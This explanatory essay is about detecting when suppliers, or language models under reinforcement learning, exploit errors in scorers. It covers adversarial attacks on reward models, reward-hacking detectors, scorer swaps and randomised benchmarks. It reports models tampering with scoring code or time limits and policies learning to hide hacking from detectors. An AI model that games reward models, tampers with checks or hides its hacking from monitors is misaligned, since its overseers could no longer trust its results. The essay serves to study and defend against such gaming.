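Searching for overrated answers is harder with a reward model, because an answer that scores highly may simply be good. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, deal with this by using a second reward model. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a language model by reinforcement learning to maximise

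target model's score − λ × second model's score

where λ is greater than 1. The formula applies only to answers that the target model scores above the average for ordinary answers to the same prompt. Other answers incur a large penalty.

True value and shared error raise both scores, so the search looks for error specific to the target scorer. If λ weights the two scores equally, the search can meet its objective with good answers that both models score highly but differently. In a test with a simulated true score, changing to equal weights cut the success rate from 93% to 16%.

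Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models and asked people who didn't know the method to compare each attack with an ordinary answer. These people judged the attack worse in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases. As a control, the researchers trained a language model on the target's score alone, for three times as long as was useful. People judged its answers worse in only 18% to 24% of cases. Many of its answers were good, with minor quirks, so a search that only maximises the score may reveal little about what the scorer overrates.

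The weaknesses differed between models. One overrated answers that merely repeated the prompt, and another overrated answers without punctuation. Attacks rarely carried over from one reward model to another, as we would expect if they exploit errors specific to one scorer. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss an answer that both reward models overrate.

They also retrained reward models with about 1,000 of the attacks labelled as bad answers. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked, and policies trained on the new reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual. However, the failed attack shows only that this search, with this second model, could no longer find weaknesses.

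Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) later searched a much larger space in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*. They had a language model write an answer, then replaced each token with another using a fixed table, which turned the text into nonsense. They trained the language model with reinforcement learning until the nonsense scored highly. The method needed only the target reward model's scores and no second reward model, because any reader can see that the text is worthless.

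They trained the attack on 10,000 prompts and tested it on 100 others, with eight responses to each. The target reward model ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark. The nonsense outscored a reference answer by GPT-5 in 97.6% of cases with one replacement table and 100% with the other. Before training, the attack with the second table succeeded in about 1% of cases, so the table alone does not explain the result.

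Random tokens never outscored the reference, but the comparison used only eight random texts per prompt, with no selection, rather than a random search with the same budget. A larger random search would probably have failed too, unless the scores have a very heavy upper tail. The random texts scored −3.4 on average, and the best of eight averaged −2.3, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.8. If the scores are roughly normal, the best of 80,000 would score about zero, far below the reference answers' average of 17.5.

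Finding inputs that a scorer overrates doesn't always require much guidance from the scorer. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) used a reward model to steer a language model towards answers that the reward model would misjudge, and compared this with random changes to existing answers and with changes that another model suggested. The two simpler methods found bad answers that the reward model overrated, which are all that someone gaming a scorer needs, but failed to find good answers that it underrated.

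### Telling exploitation from strength

An opponent that wins more after a search may have found a flaw in the target or may have become a better player. In ultimatum bargaining, the outcome can show which happened, because a competent target would never accept less than it gets by refusing. The auction has no such threshold, so the opponent may just have learned to bid better.

Play against third parties can separate the two explanations, and the best-known example comes from the board game Go. In 2022, a team including Tony Wang and Adam Gleave trained an adversary against KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. The final version of their paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, reports that the adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Human amateurs could beat the same adversary. If it had won by playing Go well, it would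 have beaten them easily too. Instead, it had learned to lead KataGo into positions that KataGo misjudged, typically by getting it to build a large ring of stones that the adversary could then surround and capture.

The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help. Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024): training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained adversary. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring.

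The machine buyer can make a similar comparison by asking other dealers to value the machines from the tester's listings. If all their valuations rise too, the tester may have presented the machines better or found an error that the dealers share, and an inspection can show which. If only his scorer's valuations rise, she has found a weakness in his scorer.

### What success and failure mean

A successful search shows that someone with the tester's access and budget can exploit the scorer. Like a rewriting test, it doesn't show that any supplier is doing so. The buyer also can't infer how much he has lost from the size of the tester's gain, because suppliers may use weaker tricks, or better ones that she didn't find.

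A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one, because suppliers need only one weakness that the buyer's tester missed. Suppose one recipe in 1,000 works and the tester tries 200 at random. The chance that she finds none that work is 0.999^200, or 82%. If 20 suppliers each try 200, the chance that at least one of them finds a working recipe is 98%, and the others can copy it.

The search may also leave out the inputs that expose the weakness. When Zhang and colleagues cut their nonsense texts to 1,792 tokens or fewer, the average score stayed below that of the reference answers. At 2,048 tokens it jumped from about 7 to over 30. A search limited to slightly shorter texts might have missed this weakness in the reward model.

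A searcher that can't or won't exploit a scorer's flaws would make almost any scorer look safe. Qin and colleagues tried to have a model write false refusals to questions that the documents did answer, to see whether rubrics would reward them. In 11 of 36 attempts, the model declined and gave the correct answer instead. In the bargaining experiments of *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), language models accurately identified the other side's priorities when given a summary of them, but didn't reliably profit from the knowledge. When only the seller had this information, the buyer did better and the seller did worse.

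A search that finds one weakness may miss others. Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, searched for ways to score against the computer-controlled goalkeeper in an ice hockey video game. They note that reinforcement learning tends to settle on a single solution, so they trained a population of attackers to find different ones. One experiment produced six strategies, similar to those that human testers had found in sessions lasting hours.

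The buyer can make a failed search more informative by first checking that the search can find a weakness he has planted. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) makes a similar comparison, though with checking programs rather than learned scorers. With a deliberately faulty maths checker, the search found a wrong answer that the checker accepted within two tries in 94 of 100 trials, and within four tries in all 100. With a strict checker, it never found one. Because the search could exploit the planted fault, its failure against the strict checker is some evidence that the strict checker has no such fault. But all the answers came from a fixed pool, so the result doesn't cover wrong answers outside it.

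## Testing whether submitted inputs follow the scorer's errors

To learn whether any supplier is exploiting his scorer now, the buyer has to find out whether the machines he is offered, or the deals that close, would change if the scorer made different errors. He can change the errors by replacing the scorer. If he can't replace it, he has to look for signs in his records, which are weaker evidence.

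### Submission, quote and acceptance

In each deal, an owner submits a machine, the buyer quotes a price, and the owner accepts or refuses. Directed search affects the submissions, because owners choose or alter their machines to suit the scorer. With informed acceptance, owners submit overrated and underrated machines alike, so the scorer's errors still average zero across all submissions, and the bias appears only among accepted deals. If the buyer quotes more than the score, the extra cost comes from his own decision, not from an error by the scorer.

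The buyer therefore needs records of the quotes that owners refused as well as those they accepted. He can then test for informed acceptance without an audit by running a second scorer on both groups. Among machines he quoted at 100, the second scorer averages 100 in both groups if owners accept for reasons unrelated to value, such as needing cash. If every owner knows what her machine is worth, it averages 97.1 on the accepted machines and 102.9 on the refused ones. With 50 machines in each group, that difference of 5.8 has a standard error of about 1.2.

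An owner can behave this way without knowing the true value. If she takes the best of several dealers' offers, she will tend to sell to this buyer when he has overrated her machine and the other dealers haven't.

### Companies that bought homes at algorithmic prices

iBuyers are the best-known case of possible informed acceptance outside the laboratory, although the evidence is indirect. *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, by Buchak, Matvos, Piskorski and Seru, examined deeds and listings from five US markets between 2013 and 2018. A simple formula using a house's recorded features, its location and the date explained over 80% of the variation in prices when an iBuyer bought or sold, compared with 68% for other transactions. Other buyers were apparently using information that the algorithms lacked, such as the view or a badly kept house next door. The owner probably knows these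 things too, and can tell when an offer is too generous.

The companies acted as if they knew of the danger. They bought nothing in the quarter of houses that such a formula prices worst, even in areas where they were active, and they earned their lowest returns on hard-to-price houses. They also paid 3.6% less than other buyers for comparable houses and resold for 1.6% more than other sellers got. The four economists take the resale premium as a sign that the houses had no more hidden defects than others. If so, the companies were limiting adverse selection in those years by paying less and avoiding hard-to-price houses.

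Deeds record only completed sales, so the study couldn't compare accepted offers with refused ones. Its estimates of the damage from adverse selection come from a model fitted to the data. In the model, iBuyers' market share falls from about 5% to just over 1% if they can't tell good houses from bad ones. Piskorski, writing for Columbia Business School, says a valuation error of just above 5% can be enough to attract the owners of problem houses.

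The model also predicts trouble for the company when houses sell very quickly. If they sell within about 30 days, the owner of a good house has little reason to accept a discount for speed, and roughly 80% of the houses that the company believes are good when it buys them are bad. In June 2021, the median listing found a buyer within 30 days in 67% of US metropolitan areas, up from 5% a year earlier. Zillow kept expanding, while other iBuyers appear to have cut back. The four economists think these conditions strongly favored adverse selection, but they decline to say exactly why Zillow pursued the strategy that led to its losses.

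Zillow blamed its forecasts for its losses on homes. It wrote down $304 million in the third quarter because it had bought homes for more than it now expected to sell them for, and it predicted further losses of $240 million to $265 million, for a total of up to $569 million (Zillow Group, 2021). It bought 9,680 homes that quarter and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). Fortune (2022) describes an overheated market in which prices were hard for the algorithm to predict.

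Investors suing Zillow blame its quotes. Their *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022) alleges that the pricing model was too cautious in early 2021, so the company made more per home than planned but missed its purchase targets. Zillow then allegedly launched "Project Ketchup", which used "overlays" to raise offers well above the algorithm's price. The allegations rest partly on accounts from former employees and a newspaper report. The appeal ruling in *Zillow Group v. Jaeger* (2026) records Zillow's argument that it didn't reveal its use of manual overlays until November 2021, so the dispute seems to be more about their effect and disclosure than their existence. The trial is due in September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*. By August 2026, Zillow had asked the Supreme Court to review the decision to let the investors sue as a class, according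 to Real Estate News' *Heavy-hitters back Zillow’s SCOTUS petition in securities case* (2026).

These explanations could all be true at once. Suppose the machine buyer adds 5 to every quote and every owner is informed. Owners now accept about 80% of the quotes instead of half, and he overpays by 7.1 per deal, of which 5 is the amount he added and 2.1 is scorer error. The scorer error per deal is lower than the usual 4.8 because many owners of underrated machines now sell too, but his total loss has more than doubled.

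Zillow's internal records could help separate the causes. A bad market forecast would affect the houses Zillow failed to buy as much as those it bought. If owners instead used what they knew about their houses to decide whether to accept, the refused houses would be worth more than accepted ones with the same offer. Many of the owners who refused probably sold to someone else soon afterwards, and those sale prices would show what the refused houses were worth.

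### Swapping the scorer

To test for directed search, the buyer trains a second scorer, B, that is as accurate as his current one, A, but makes different errors. He adjusts both scorers to give the same average score on ordinary machines, then chooses at random which one sets the quotes. Both score every submission, whether or not it leads to a deal, but suppliers never see the scores from the one he didn't choose.

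For each machine, he calculates A's score minus B's. The true value and the shared error are in both scores, so they cancel, leaving the difference between the scorers' own errors. He doesn't need an audit to measure it. The invented results are:

| Scorer setting the quotes | Submissions | Average of A − B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | +3.1 |
| B | 150 | −2.4 |

The contrast between the two averages is 3.1 − (−2.4), or 5.5. Within each group, the differences have a standard deviation of 7, so

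standard error = 7 × √(1/150 + 1/150) = 0.81

and z is 6.8. Suppliers are sending machines that A overrates relative to B when A sets the quotes, and the reverse when B does. A change in the market can't easily explain this, because the buyer assigned the scorers at random.

The contrast doesn't depend on the scorers having the same average. If every score from A were 2 higher, both averages would rise by 2 and the contrast would stay at 5.5. Matching the averages is still sensible, because a scorer that gives higher scores overall might attract different kinds of machines.

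When a scorer sets the quotes, its error on the submitted machines rises by about 2.75 on average, which is half of the contrast. Some of this rise may come from suppliers holding back machines that the current scorer underrates. That would raise the average error even if no machine were overpriced, so the buyer still needs an audit to learn what the adaptation costs him.

He should calculate the contrast over all submissions, because closed deals can show one even when nobody has adapted their submissions:

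| Invented case | Contrast, all submissions | Contrast, closed deals |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody adapts and every owner sells | 0 | 0 |
| Owners sell at any quote above 100 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Owners sell if the quote is at least the true value | 0 | 7.2 |
| Suppliers adapt and every owner sells | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Owners who sell at any quote above 100 are choosing only by score, but the closed deals still show a contrast of 4.3. The buyer can distinguish these owners from informed ones by comparing machines whose owners accepted a quote with machines whose owners refused the same quote.

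The z of 6.8 is also correct only if the submissions are independent. Suppose 20 suppliers each sent 15 submissions to the same scorer, and any two submissions from one supplier have a correlation of 0.1. The variance is then 2.4 times as large and z falls to 4.4, which is still strong evidence.

With reinforcement learning, a developer has to swap reward models during training, because a policy stops adapting to the reward model once training ends. She can train two copies of a policy from the same starting point, one against each reward model, and then score both copies' answers with both reward models.

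### How long to wait, and what the swap misses

Suppliers can adapt only to errors they have had a chance to learn. If the buyer chose a scorer at random for each new machine, suppliers would have to prepare the machine before knowing which scorer would value it. The contrast over submissions would then be zero, even if suppliers were trying to exploit both scorers. Each supplier therefore needs to deal with one scorer for long enough to learn its errors. Choosing a scorer at random for each machine isn't a problem when testing for informed acceptance, because owners decide after they see the quote.

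Adaptation can also be harder to detect when suppliers adjust slowly. A supplier who has learned what A scores highly may keep preparing machines to suit A for some time after the buyer switches to B. If he needs two months to adjust and the buyer changes scorers every month, many of the submissions in B's group will still suit A, and the contrast will shrink. The buyer can exclude the first weeks after each change from the analysis, or plot the contrast against the number of quotes a supplier has had from the current scorer. A contrast that starts near zero and grows with the number of quotes is good evidence of learning. However, suppliers who hear about the trial may avoid exploiting the scorers until it ends.

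The swap can't detect a trick that works on both scorers, so a contrast of zero doesn't show that the suppliers are honest. Suppose paint adds 5 to A's scores and 3 to B's. Suppliers gain by painting whichever scorer sets the quotes, so they paint every machine. A − B then averages +2 whichever scorer is used, and the contrast is zero. The buyer could still notice the +2 by comparing these machines with ones that nobody had reason to paint, on which A − B averages zero. If paint added 5 to both scores, A − B would average zero on both groups, and he would need an audit to detect the painting's effect.

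### Clues in the buyer's records

Buyers who have only one scorer, or who can't experiment on their suppliers, can check for patterns that adaptation would probably leave, although each pattern has innocent explanations.

If a few suppliers have found a weakness, the losses should be concentrated among them. But one supplier always has the worst record, even if all are honest. In the earlier example, where the buyer lost 1.2 per deal over 20 suppliers, the worst supplier would show an average loss of about 6.5 even if all 20 were alike. The buyer can use a bad record to decide which supplier to watch, then judge that supplier on new deals. If the losses continue, the supplier may be exploiting a weakness or may only be selling worn machines.

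Directed search should also become more successful with practice, whereas an informed owner knows her own machine from the start. The buyer can calculate the remainders from the excess-gap test for each supplier's early and later deals. Suppose they average 0.4 over the first ten deals with each of 20 suppliers and 2.9 over the fourth ten. If the deals are independent, the increase of 2.5 has a standard error of about 0.5. The buyer should follow the same suppliers throughout, because those who do badly may leave, and the average among the rest can then rise even if nobody learns. The scorer may also have become less accurate with age, so the buyer should check newcomers over the same months, since they face the same scorer with less practice.

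A pass mark can make exploitation easier to detect. Suppose the buyer considers only machines that score at least 110. Of 5,000 machines from the ordinary market, about 127 would score within one point below the mark and 115 within one point above it. If he finds 88 below and 154 above, the share above is 64% instead of the expected 48%, which gives a z of 5.

McCrary (2008), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, developed a more careful version for economists who compare people just above and below a cut-off. It counts the scores in narrow bins, none of which straddles the cut-off, then smooths the counts separately on each side and tests whether the two curves meet at the cut-off. McCrary found no jump at the winning threshold in popular elections to the US House of Representatives, where nobody can control the vote that precisely, but did find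 one in votes on the floor of the House, where members can coordinate.

The test detects only suppliers who know the mark and can aim for it. A supplier who adds the same coat of paint to every machine shifts all of his scores and causes no jump. A jump can also occur because suppliers resubmit an unchanged machine until random variation between scorings puts it over the mark, or because the buyer's own staff round scores up. Scoring the machines again would help identify the resubmissions, since many would fall back below 110.

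### Cheating teachers and the retest

Clues like these are more convincing in combination, especially if a fresh measurement follows. To find Chicago public school teachers who had altered pupils' answers on standardised tests, Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for classes whose scores rose unusually fast one year but did not keep the gain the next, and whose answer sheets had suspicious patterns, such as many pupils giving the same run of answers. They estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms each year.

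Neither clue would be enough alone, because regression to the mean also produces a large gain followed by a fall, and pupils with the same teacher may make the same mistakes.

Jacob and Levitt checked their method in a companion study, *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2003). In spring 2002, the school district retested more than 100 classrooms, including classes the method had flagged as probable cheating, classes with large gains but no suspicious answers, and classes chosen at random. Scores fell sharply in the suspected classes, while the other two groups kept their gains.

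The honest high scorers make this result persuasive, because if the suspected classes had merely been lucky, other classes with large gains should have fallen back too. The machine buyer could copy the design by photographing the machines himself from three groups of suppliers: those he suspects, others whose machines score as highly, and a random sample. A larger fall in the suspects' scores would be evidence that their presentation had inflated them. This test wouldn't reveal a trick that also works in the new photographs, such as a coat of paint.

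### Whether a model depends on its test set

A benchmark is also a kind of scorer, and its errors depend partly on which questions it contains. When researchers use the same test set for years, they may end up selecting models that suit those questions. *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples* (Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári, 2019) introduces a way to test image classifiers for this without a new test set.

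Their test compares two estimates of a model's error rate. One is the ordinary share of test images that the model gets wrong. For the other, they shift some of the correctly classified images by a few pixels so that the model gets them wrong. Counting these new errors in full would exaggerate the error rate, so they weight each error by how common its image is in the original data compared with the altered data. For example, suppose two correctly classified images, once shifted, become identical to another image that the model already got wrong. There are now three errors instead of one, and each counts as one-third of an error.

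If the model is independent of the test images, both estimates equal its true error rate on average. If someone has fitted the model to those images, the ordinary error rate is too low, while the second estimate should be less affected because it includes images that the model has not seen. The test raises an alarm when the difference between the estimates exceeds

√(2v × ln(3/δ) / m) + 6 × ln(3/δ) / m

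Here m is the number of test images, v is the variance of the difference for a single image, and δ is the allowed false-alarm rate. With made-up values of 10,000 images, a variance of 0.02 and a 5% false-alarm rate, the difference would have to exceed 0.65 percentage points.

Werpachowski and colleagues applied the test to well-known classifiers for ImageNet, a large image benchmark. In every case they examined, it detected that the models depended on their training images, which shows that it can find strong dependence. It found no dependence on the test images, which agrees with other research, but the test could have missed a weaker dependence.

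The method requires correct labels, changes to the input that leave the right answer the same, and a way to calculate the weights. These requirements are manageable for small image shifts but much harder to meet for essays or machine listings. Like the leaderboard correction of Xu and colleagues, the method may also fail to detect tuning to a benchmark's general style.

### Reading the transcript

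When the supplier is a language model, the investigator may have a transcript of how it produced its answer. The transcript might show the model reading the answer key or rewriting the program that checks its work. This is more direct evidence than a pattern in the scores, but there are usually too many transcripts for people to read.

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested whether other language models can detect reward hacking by reading transcripts. It combined parts of eleven public datasets, 92,761 entries in all, covering behaviour from padded answers to tampering with the scoring code. Inexpensive models with no special training for the task then read 5,021 transcripts from six of the datasets and estimated the probability that each showed reward hacking.

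The best model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, gave a hacked transcript a higher probability of being hacked than a clean one in about 96% of random pairs. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did almost as well and wrongly flagged 2.2% of clean transcripts, compared with 35.3% for GPT-5 Nano. When hacking is rare, even a 2.2% false positive rate can make most alarms false, as with the Evaluator Stress Test.

The detectors did worse on long transcripts of models using tools, which are probably closest to the cases that would worry an investigator. For the four strongest models with results on all six datasets, accuracy was 10.7 to 15.9 points lower on these transcripts than on the others, and the share of hacked transcripts they caught was 25 to 28 points lower. Quan and colleagues caution that the datasets also differ in subject, length and labelling, so tool use itself may not be the reason. Accuracy was lowest when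 a model interfered with the testing environment, for example by changing a time limit, but there were at most 43 such cases.

Removing the model's written reasoning from the transcripts improved a small Qwen detector but made Qwen 3.5 Flash slightly worse, so how much of the transcript to show depends on the detector. An investigator should test a detector on labelled transcripts from the system in question before relying on it.

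A clean transcript doesn't rule out gaming. A policy that learned to write long answers because its reward model overrated them may just write a long answer, with nothing in the transcript to explain why. Swapping in a second reward model during training could detect this, provided the second model doesn't also overrate long answers. The detector is also a learned scorer, and training a policy to avoid its alarms may teach the policy to hide its hacking better.

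### Randomised evaluation

Drawing a scorer at random for each machine spoils the test for directed search, but it may discourage suppliers from searching. A trick that adds 5 to A's scores and nothing to B's adds only 2.5 on average if the supplier can't tell which scorer he will face.

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation* (2026), analyse the same idea for AI benchmarks. In their model, an evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter to society. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, a developer does best by training for that set and may neglect everything else. If the evaluator draws tasks at random from a private collection, the developer does best by training for every task it thinks the collection might contain. This can include tasks that aren't in the collection, but only while the developer believes they might be.

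Repeated evaluations gradually give the collection away. Suppose the evaluator reveals k tasks per round. In the model, if the developer starts with an accurate view of which tasks matter, the loss to society after t rounds is at most

4B × kt / (kt + F)

where F is the number of tasks that matter and B is the largest possible difference between two models' performance on any one task. With 400 tasks and 50 rounds, revealing one task per round limits the loss to 11% of 4B, while revealing eight raises the limit to 50%. But a score based on one task is very noisy. Averaging over eight cuts the variance to about an eighth.

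Truong and colleagues propose that evaluators keep looking for neglected areas, using sources such as users' reports of failures, and add tasks to cover them. They simulated this with 400 tasks based on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions, and an evaluator whose own tasks covered four of eight underlying skills. The loss peaked and then declined with these corrections, but without them it kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks per round.

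The simulated developer followed the model's rules, so these results don't show how real developers would respond. Private tasks also make it harder for outsiders to check an evaluation. In the simulations, the worst results came from revealing many tasks and rarely correcting the collection. Truong and colleagues say many benchmarks work this way by default.
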